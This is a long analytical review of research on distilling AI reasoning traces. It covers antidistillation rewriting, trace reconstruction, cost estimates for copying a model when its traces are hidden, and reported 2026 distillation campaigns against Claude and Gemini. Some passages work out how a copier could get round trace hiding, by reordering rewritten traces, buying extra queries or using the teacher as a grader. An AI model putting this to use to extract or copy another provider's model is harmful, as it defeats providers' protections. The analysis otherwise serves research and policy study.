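A trace that omits part of the model's reasoning can still be good training material. The student results so far don't explain why, because a real trace differs from an answer or a summary in its length, steps, order and style all at once. Other experiments changed only one or two of these properties, using text that the researchers could read. They suggest that a student needs complete steps, in an order it can reproduce and a form that suits it. Whether the steps were correct mattered surprisingly little in one experiment, but its questions needed hardly any written working.

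### The same information in a different order

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, rewrote real traces so that people could still follow them but student models would learn less from them. They propose this as a defence that would let a provider show users more than a summary. Their method, PART, turns self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's" into plain statements and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it.

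The reason for the first change comes from the way training corrects the student. Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, and training adjusts those scores. If the student gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, and the teacher actually wrote token $y$, the squared size of the correction is

$$\sum_i p_i^2+1-2p_y.$$

With only two possible tokens, this measure of the correction is 0.02 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 if the probability was 0.1. Unexpected tokens therefore cause most of the correction. Ding and colleagues found that words like "Hmm" and "Wait" remained less predictable than the average token throughout training, so they expected that removing these words would disrupt learning.

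The second change relies on a difference between reading and writing. A reader can accept a conclusion first and check the steps afterwards, as with a lemma and its proof. But a student that learns this order has to write the conclusion before working it out. For 12 times 15, it would have to write 180 before writing either of the partial products, 150 and 30.

GPT-4o rewrote about 17,000 traces. The researchers trained a small model on those rewrites and used it to rewrite a larger set of about 114,000. The table gives each student's average score on MATH500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

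| Student | Set of traces | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Smaller | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Smaller | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Smaller | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Smaller | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Smaller | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Larger | 56.1 | 43.6 |

Every student did worse with the rewritten traces, and the drop had no clear relation to the student's size. It was about the same for the largest and smallest students, and on the smaller set it was greatest for the 14-billion-parameter student.

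Ding and colleagues' comparison does not include the student model before training, but Zhang and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured 71.2% on MATH500. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, it scored 83.1% after training on the original traces and 70.9% after training on the rewritten ones. The two papers ran their tests differently, so the comparison with the untrained score is rough, but it suggests that rewriting removed the whole benefit on that test.

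The rewritten traces kept most of the information. About 91% of the original segments had a close match in the rewritten traces, compared with 18% in summaries of the same traces. Most of the 31 people surveyed thought the rewritten traces were about as informative as the originals. So a recovered trace could score well on overlap with the original and still be much worse for training if its steps were in the wrong order.

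Ding and colleagues always changed the order and removed the self-talk together, so their experiment can't show which change caused the harm. They also had no control in which GPT-4o reworded the traces but kept the order and self-talk. The order seems the more likely cause, since Lee and colleagues found similar harm from traces that state the final answer early. But removing the self-talk may also matter. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking appears mostly where a model's predicted answer really changes, so a student that never sees "Wait" may get less practice at revising its answer.

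Students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer originals, so collecting more data would be an expensive way around PART. But a copier could try having another model put the steps back in order, a further weakness that the paper doesn't test. This should be easier than trace inversion, because the rewritten traces still contain all the steps.

### Correct steps and readable steps

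Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the steps in a trace have to be right. Their main questions came from CoTemp QA, which gives a list of dated facts about a person and asks, for example, who else employed that person while they held a certain job. A program wrote a short trace for each question, naming the relevant fact and the relation between the dates. In a second set, it named a wrong fact and a wrong relation but kept the correct final answer.

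| What the student trained on | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched student) | 6.4 | 7.5 | – |
| Answers | 60.3 | 44.7 | 82.9 |
| Correct traces and answers | 52.9 | 39.6 | 82.0 |
| Wrong traces and correct answers | 63.9 | 45.6 | 79.3 |

The two small students did 11 and 6 points better with wrong traces than with correct ones, while the larger student did slightly worse with the wrong ones. Results on two other sets of questions were mixed. Correct traces beat wrong ones by 5 to 6 points on real search queries from Microsoft's Bing. On simple reading-comprehension puzzles, both small students did best with answers alone.

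A student can often find the answers to such questions directly in the text, so it may learto ignore a wrong trace. A student trained on correct traces may instead learn to rely on the fact it just wrote down, so when it picks the wrong fact, its answer will be wrong too. This is a guess, but it would explain why students trained on correct traces did worse on CoTemp QA than students trained without traces. It also suggests that wrong steps would do more harm in a long calculation, where the student needs the intermediate results. Bhambri and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions of this kind.

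They also trained students on DeepSeek-R1's traces for CoTemp QA, on summaries of those traces, and on explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote afterwards. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces gave the lowest accuracy.

People's preferences were almost the reverse. The researchers showed each kind of trace to 25 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how well it helped them understand the model's answer. The program's traces scored 4.86, the summaries 4.53, the explanations 4.29 and R1's traces 3.31. R1's traces were also by far the most tiring to read, scoring 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the program's.

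The confusing text may not be what helps students, because R1's traces are also much more detailed. In one example, the R1 trace goes through the dates of nine other employers and rules out seven, while the program's trace only names the two that match. A student that imitates R1 therefore practises comparing the dates, which a student that imitates the program has to do without writing anything down. Still, the experiment shows that a text's clarity to human readers is a poor guide to its value as training material, which fits the results for PART.

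### Why a cut trace can be worse than none

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate websites. They used 2,322 successful sessions recorded from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with about 16,000 steps in total. Each step contains the page, some visible reasoning and an action such as a click. They then repeated the training with the reasoning removed or cut off after a fixed number of characters. They tested the resulting models on 381 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites.

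| Reasoning in the training text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None, only actions | 33.6% |
| Each block cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each block cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |
| No training (untouched student) | 31.0% |

Complete reasoning accounts for about three quarters of the student's improvement over its performance before training. The reasoning blocks averaged about 1,000 characters, so the shortened versions typically kept a half or a quarter of the text. Students trained on either shortened version did worse than those trained without reasoning.

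Lù and Reddy attribute this to the student learning to stop in the middle of a thought. Suppose a block describes the page, compares two buttons and then chooses one. If the text stops before the choice, the student practises writing half a comparison and then clicking a button for no stated reason. When it works alone, it will again write half a comparison and have to act on it. A student trained only on actions learns to go straight from the page to the click, which is harder than reasoning first but at least consistent.

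The evidence for this is stronger at 250 characters, where the difference from no reasoning is 26 tasks, than at 500, where it is only ten tasks and could be chance. Lù and Reddy didn't train a student on short but complete reasoning, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of a broken ending from that of having less text.

If the same thing happens with mathematical traces, a copier might do better to discard copies that are too short, which were the most common failure in *EchoCoT*, than to train on them. The traces that Lu and colleagues elicited were also short, but a condensed account that reaches its conclusion doesn't have this problem.

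The complete reasoning in this experiment was the text Gemini showed to the user, and its hidden trace remained unavailable. When Lù and Reddy allowed Gemini more hidden reasoning and trained the same student on those sessions, the student completed only 24.4% of the tasks, less than before any training. Gemini's visible text did not get longer. They hypothesize that Gemini did more of the work in its hidden trace and only summarized it in the visible text. They couldn't check this, and a 17-point drop is a lot to attribute to how much the text explains. But if they are right, a model's visible reasoning can become less useful to a copier when more of its reasoning is hidden.

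### Traces written to suit the student

If the form of a trace matters, a copier might do well to take only the answers from the teacher and write new traces for its student. Wang designed TraceForge to do this. Its generator is trained on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a strong model from the student's family, to write Qwen's trace given the conversation and the answer. A second model, the critic, is trained to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two then train against each other for five rounds. Given an answer from another company's model, the generator writes a trace in Qwen's style that leads to that answer.

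An OpenAI model judged how likely the traces were to be genuine. It gave the generator's traces an average of 0.54 before the contest with the critic and 0.68 after it, compared with 0.66 for real Qwen traces. These scores measure style, and a trace can score well even if its reasoning is wrong.

The same paper's trace inversion results were very poor, but its main comparison is with reasoning from Fable 5, an Anthropic model. All the students below had the same 5,000 coding questions.

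| Source of the reasoning | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |

Wang concludes that a student learns more from traces in the style of its own model family than from the original model's reasoning. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. The difference on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164, and at one earlier checkpoint the Fable 5 student was ahead by 10 points. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints.

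A bigger problem is that the Fable 5 reasoning may not be Fable 5's real trace. It comes from a public collection of coding sessions, and Anthropic's service shows users at most a summary. The paper calls this text real but also says no provider supplies the real trace. So TraceForge may have beaten only a summary, which would be much less surprising.

The last row also counts against style as the main explanation. Qwen3.8-Max's own traces are in the family style by definition, yet the student trained on them did much worse. But the answers in that row also came from Qwen3.8-Max, so their quality may explain the gap. Wang acknowledges that the comparisons don't isolate style.

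REDIST, the method in *Beyond the Answer*, tests fit better because it starts from the student's own attempts. The training questions come from MuSiQue, where the student has to link several facts from the supplied passages. The student attempts each question four times, and the method selects one attempt as a draft. If the draft's answer is correct, a second model revises the draft. If the answer is wrong, the second model is given the correct one and repairs the draft. An untrained copy of the student reads the resulting versions, and the method keeps the one that makes this copy most confident in the correct answer.

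The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's answers exactly matched the correct ones. The model was trained only on MuSiQue, so the other two columns show how well the training transferred to other question sets.

| What the student trained on | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched student) | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Its own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
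| Traces rewritten without its draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

For the fourth row, the second model had the same passages and the same access to answers as in REDIST but not the student's draft, and the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 20 points lower. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a trace should fit the student, although a draft may also help the second model write better reasoning.

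Whether answers or traces worked better also depended on the test. All four students in the paper did better on MuSiQue when trained on answers than when trained on their own attempts, but worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For Qwen3-4B, the difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA was only half a point. Testing a student only on questions like those it was trained on could therefore underestimate what traces contribute.

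Another comparison used the same REDIST text and changed only which tokens the student was trained to predict. When trained on only the answer tokens, the student still scored 57.3% on MuSiQue but fell to 41.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When trained on only the trace tokens, it scored 40.4% and 47.8%. So the student had to practise writing both the trace and the answer, and having the trace present in the text wasn't enough.

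The unedited traces in these experiments are the student's own, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have learned more from a stronger model's real traces.

### Learning the teacher's habits from its answers

Trace inversion learns to write like one source model, whichever teacher supplies the answers. Shen and colleagues tried to make a single reconstruction model adapt to the teacher. They collected answers and native traces from four open-weight model families (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen) and had other models invent further traces for the same questions and answers. They then trained Qwen3-4B to prefer the native trace $z^+$ to an invented one $z^-$. If $p$ is the question and answer, the training minimises

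$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{R(z^+\mid p)}{R_0(z^+\mid p)}-\log\frac{R(z^-\mid p)}{R_0(z^-\mid p)}\right]\right).$$

Here $R$ is the probability the model now assigns to a trace, and $R_0$ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the native trace has gained more probability than the invented one. Both traces are paired with the same question and answer, so the model has to learn which kind of reasoning goes with which kind of answer.

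To test this, Shen and colleagues reconstructed traces from two models' answers to the same mathematics problem, using only answers that agreed on the result. A Gemini model judged which reconstruction was more like the first model's native trace. With ties counted as half, it chose the one made from that model's own answer 57% to 65% of the time for the four families. The figure was 61% for MiMo, a family not used in the training. Chance would be 50%, so an answer reveals a little about how the model that wrote it reasons.

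With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on MATH500 when trained on reconstructed traces than when trained on Luna's answers alone. With open-weight teachers, Shen and colleagues could also train students on the real traces, and they report that students trained on reconstructed traces did as well or better on several benchmarks.

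That result could depend on the student's size. A student with 1.5 billion parameters may struggle to imitate the long traces of a model hundreds of times larger, and text from a 4-billion-parameter model in its own family is probably easier to learn. A larger student might do better with the real traces. Each score also comes from a single run with one response per question.

### How the kinds of training text rank

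Only Lu and colleagues trained the same student on all five kinds of text. In their totals with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the order from least to most useful was answers, summaries, reconstructed traces, elicited traces and real traces. The table compares this order with the other results.

| Training text, least useful first | Results that support its place | Results that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
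| Answers | Lowest total in Lu and colleagues; lower than reconstructed and real traces for Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student on MATH500 and JEEBench | Better than GPT-5 mini's summaries on both of those tests; better than short correct traces in Bhambri and colleagues; better than the student's own attempts on MuSiQue |
| Summaries | Better than answers with R1 or Qwen3-32B as the teacher | Better than reconstructed traces on JEE mathematics in Lu and colleagues (29.4% against 21.8%) |
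| Reconstructed traces | Better than answers and summaries in Zhang and colleagues' tests of the Qwen student on MATH500 and JEEBench | As good as real traces or better for the small student in Shen and colleagues; better than elicited traces on AIME 2025 |
| Elicited traces | Second-highest total in Lu and colleagues | Better than real traces on MATH500 (72.8% against 70.0%) |
| Real traces | Highest total in Lu and colleagues; highest on MATH500 in Zhang and colleagues | Not the best choice for Qwen3-8B in Bhambri and colleagues |

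The advantage of real traces over bare answers is the most reliable part of this ranking, at least in mathematics. The order of the middle three is much less certain. Summaries and reconstructed traces had nearly the same total, and more than half of elicited traces' lead over summaries comes from the two small AIME exams. A higher rank also doesn't necessarily mean the training helped, since only elicited and real traces raised the student's total above its level before training.

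Most of the students had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the ranking of traces, summaries and answers may change with size. In Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, wrong traces worked better than correct ones for the two smallest students but worse for the larger one. Answers may still rank below summaries for bigger students, since they also lowered the MATH500 score of Lu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student more than summaries did.

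Traces also have an advantage in mathematics, because its problems often need long written working and have answers that are easy to check. The order was different for questions about a supplied text, where a student can often find the answer without writing any steps. Coding agents would be a more important target for a copier, but the only student results for them here come from Wang's single runs, which were unstable. In the closest well-documented case, Lù and Reddy's web agent, training on complete visible reasoning scored 7.9 points higher than training on actions alone.

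## What hiding traces adds to the cost of copying a model

Hiding the traces adds little to the cost of copying a model, at least at the scale of the published experiments. The bigger effect is that the student model is worse, and how much worse depends on how far the teacher is ahead of the best open-weight model, whose traces are free. Hiding traces doesn't prevent copying that needs only the teacher's answers or its judgement, and much of the copying providers reported in 2026 seems to have been of that kind.

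### What a copier pays for

If a copier sends $N$ queries to the teacher, the total cost is roughly

$$C=N(q+a)+R+T.$$

Here $q$ is the provider's charge per query, and $a$ is the cost per query of getting access and replacing banned accounts. $R$ is the cost of rebuilding the traces, and $T$ is the cost of training the student.

Hiding the trace adds $R$ but leaves $q$ unchanged, because providers charge for the reasoning whether or not they show it. It may also increase $N$, and therefore $T$, if the copier needs more examples to make up for their lower quality. It increases $a$ mainly if the copier asks the model for its reasoning, since a provider can look for such requests.

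Zhang and colleagues report that 10,000 queries to GPT-5 mini cost \$70.13, at \$0.25 per million input tokens and \$2 per million output tokens. The model wrote about 3,218 hidden tokens per query, or 32 million in total. These cost about \$64, so 92% of the money went on text the buyer never sees. The remaining \$6 is too little to include the summaries, which would have cost nearly \$14 at the same rate, so OpenAI apparently didn't charge for them separately.

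The sums stay small for a larger dataset. Sending all of the roughly 114,000 questions in OpenThoughts to GPT-5 mini would cost about \$800.

A frontier model costs more per token and may also write longer traces. Suppose its price is \$25 per million output tokens. If its traces were as long as GPT-6 Astra's in the Aalborg mathematics experiment (2,903 tokens), the hidden reasoning for 114,000 questions would cost about \$8,300. If they were as long as Claude Opus 4.8's (24,087 tokens), it would cost about \$69,000. The larger sum is a lot for a student project, but very little for a company that trains its own large models.

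### How many more queries a copier needs

A copier could try to make up for worse traces by buying more answers. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries to GPT-5 mini, using the inversion model trained on R1's traces. The table compares the resulting students with one trained on R1's real traces.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 reconstructed traces | 67.0% | 38.8% |
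| 10,000 reconstructed traces | 77.6% | 42.3% |
| 15,000 reconstructed traces | 80.8% | 47.3% |
| 10,000 real R1 traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |

If accuracy rises linearly between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, the student would match one trained on the 10,000 real traces after about 13,400 queries on MATH500 and 12,500 on JEEBench. That is 34% more queries on MATH500, or about \$24 in extra charges, and 25% more on JEEBench, or about \$18.

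These figures are only an illustration because the real traces come from R1, while the reconstructed ones lead to GPT-5 mini's answers. If training on GPT-5 mini's own hidden traces worked better than training on R1's, the true penalty would be larger. The differences are also small, since 2.2 points on MATH500 is 11 problems.

More queries don't always help. With only 5,000 queries, the student did worse on MATH500 than it had before any training (71.2%). On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it scored 28.9% with 10,000 reconstructed traces and 33.2% with R1's real ones. Accuracy there fell slightly as the number of queries rose, so a copier could not have closed that gap by buying more answers.

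The other costs below are rough estimates. They use the common rule of thumb that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. They also assume that an A100, the type of chip Zhang and colleagues used, rents for \$2 per hour and that traces are about as long as R1's.

| Cost | Traces visible (10,000 queries) | Traces hidden (13,400 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | \$70 | \$94 |
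| Training the inversion model | – | \$40 |
| Writing the reconstructed traces | – | \$20 |
| Training the student | \$40 | \$50 |
| Total | \$110 | \$204 |

On these assumptions, hiding the traces nearly doubles the cost of copying but adds less than \$100. The copier pays to train the inversion model only once, so that expense is a smaller share of the total in a larger project. The table leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which would probably cost far more than everything it includes.

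### When the best open model is weaker than the teacher

The calculation above assumes that the copier already has free traces from a model about as good as the teacher, such as R1's traces for these questions, which were already public. A copier with such traces has little reason to pay to query the teacher.

A copier has more to gain when the teacher is clearly better than every open-weight model, but then the copier also loses more when the traces are hidden. The experiments with R1 as the teacher show this best because they compare its real traces with reconstructed ones. When the inversion model learned from R1-Distill, the reconstructed traces raised the Qwen student's MATH500 score by 0.6 points, while R1's real traces raised it by 8.6. On JEEBench, the gains were 8.0 points with reconstructed traces and 16.5 with real ones. Hiding the traces removed nearly all the benefit on MATH500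 and about half on JEEBench, even though the copier still had summaries. The Llama student lost about 64% of the benefit on MATH500 and 34% on JEEBench.

When the inversion model was trained on R1's own traces, the Qwen student came within 2.2 points of the result for real traces on MATH500 and matched it on JEEBench, without any summaries. The penalty therefore depends heavily on the quality of the open traces. The gap between R1-Distill, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, and R1 was unusually large, and a well-funded copier would have a much better source of traces.

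Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to gain an advantage over training on free traces as the teacher's lead grows, and they could well be right. But it could also fall further behind training on the teacher's real traces, because the inversion model would have to invent steps for problems that its own source can't solve.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on the American government's response, puts the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier, a fairly small gap. If that lag holds, in about eight months developers will be able to get free traces from open-weight models as good as today's best. Hiding traces would then only delay access to reasoning of that quality. The memo adds that distillation has probably helped these models keep up, so better protection might also lengthen the delay.

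Researchers could measure the penalty directly with a strong open-weight teacher. They would train one group of students on the teacher's real traces and another on traces rebuilt by a model that had learned from an open-weight model eight months older than the teacher. Repeating this with different numbers of queries would show whether the second group ever catches up and, if so, how much extra data it needs.

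### The campaigns reported in 2026

Real copying campaigns are much larger than these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign against Gemini but doesn't name who was behind it.

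| Accused | Target | Reported scale | What the campaign sought | Was reasoning a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | Yes, including explanations of finished answers |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Yes; it tried to obtain and rebuild traces in a later phase |
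| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding by agents and tool use | Anthropic mentions no attempt to get traces |
| Not named | Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English | Yes, full traces |

Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the internal traces. It attributes such attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world.

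In a letter of 12 February to the US House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that the letter describes access through third-party routers and unauthorized resellers.

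Beijing has called the accusations "baseless", according to AI CERTs. The evidence comes mainly from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and outsiders can't check how they identified the culprits. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But it gives some detail about its methods, such as matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their services.

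MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's report, and apparently wanted Claude's coding and tool use more than its hidden reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that ordinary outputs are worth collecting on a large scale even when the traces are hidden. The traces may still be valuable, since MiniMax might have collected them too if Anthropic had displayed them.

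Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the three campaigns obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. At the assumed price of \$25 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost about \$4 million to \$10 million. The actual charge was probably lower if the total includes input tokens, which usually cost less.

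CNAS says that even a third of this total would exceed the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates R1's fine-tuning data at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate would be 8 to 21 times that, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The three companies' shares were also very unequal, with DeepSeek having less than 1% of the exchanges. If those were of average length, DeepSeek got only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

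Account bans probably add little to the cost per exchange. Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so even if replacing an account cost \$10, that would add only 1.5 cents to each exchange. CNAS found that at least one reseller lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs. Bans can still slow a campaign, and the average doesn't show how long individual accounts lasted.

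### Copying without traces

A copier can use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several solutions, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write solutions like the highest-scoring ones. The copier needs only the scores, so hiding the teacher's reasoning doesn't hinder this method, though the copier still pays for that reasoning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way, having it grade against written criteria for each task.

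A good grader matters most where a simple check isn't enough. CNAS points out that a developer needs a strong model to judge whether a large program still works properly after a rewrite in another programming language, but not to check that 1 + 2 = 3. Copiers can have the teacher grade work, remove errors from existing training data, or write new tasks for the student to practise on, all without seeing its traces.

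For problems with checkable answers, a developer may not need the teacher. The student tries each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training reinforces the attempts that worked. Similar training produced many of the original traces.

The method has a limit, because the student must sometimes succeed for there to be anything to reinforce. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

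$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 16 attempts, that chance is 97% if $p$ is 0.2, but only 1.6% if $p$ is 0.001. Traces from a stronger model could help a student start solving the harder problems, and reinforcement learning could then continue the training. Hiding traces should therefore matter most for problems that neither the student nor any open-weight model can yet solve, because the copier has cheaper ways to get started on easier ones.

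It is still unclear how much any of these methods has contributed to the accused companies' models. CNAS argues that continuing such large campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. That is a fair argument for the value of distillation in general, but it provides little evidence about the value of traces. Toner (2026), who leads a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She said that distillation can speed up or replace parts of training but can't copy a whole model, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

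In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's report, yet its models are among China's strongest. This is some evidence against a large effect. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and OpenAI says DeepSeek was copying OpenAI's models too.

A direct test would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be due to distillation or to what their developers chose to work on.

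### How providers and governments responded

Providers also use defences other than hiding traces. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect coordinated accounts and requests for reasoning that could serve as training data. It also shares warning signs with other companies and is developing ways to make its outputs less useful for copying. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that some of Google's real-time defences can make a student model worse. Neither company has published figures showing how well these measures work or how often they affect honest customers.

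On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on what it called "industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to share information with American companies. The office acknowledged that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Daily AI Bites, 2026). But according to ASIS International, it also warned that they can appear to perform about as well on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

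A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish foreign copiers.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, an earlier memo, recommends that the government consider trade restrictions and sanctions on companies that copy models. It argues that copying will continue without such penalties because its expected cost is "trivial" compared with what copiers gain. Published prices support the claim that the cost is low, but the gain is harder to establish, and the memo acknowledges that a teacher's outputs don't always improve a student. CNAS cautions that the main trade blacklist may not stop American providers from serving a listed company, because the government doesn't currently treat API access as a controlled export.

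Measures against copying also burden legitimate users. Toner warns that many of them are likely to flag ordinary customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers often used those routes, so honest applicants now face the stricter checks too.

Hidden traces are also a particular problem for developers who want to know why a model made a mistake, because they have no good substitute for the real text, while someone copying the model sometimes does.

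That is a strong objection to hiding traces if the only reason to hide them is to protect against copying. The objection is weaker when the teacher is well ahead of the open-weight models, because the R1 experiments suggest that rebuilt traces can then lose half or more of the benefit of real ones. So far, the evidence for such a large loss comes from two small students and one very weak source of traces.

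Hiding traces may also have a legal benefit. Sokhansanj argues that distillation is usually not theft of a trade secret, because copiers receive the same kind of output as any other customer. He says the case would be different if they obtained full, non-public reasoning chains, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. A month later, Panfilov and colleagues and the CISPA researchers showed that outsiders could obtain such text, although not that any competitor had. Trade secret law requires owners to make reasonable efforts to keep their information secret, and hiding traces is one such effort. If courts accepted that argument, a company that trained on genuine hidden traces would face a legal risk that it could avoid by training on reconstructed ones.
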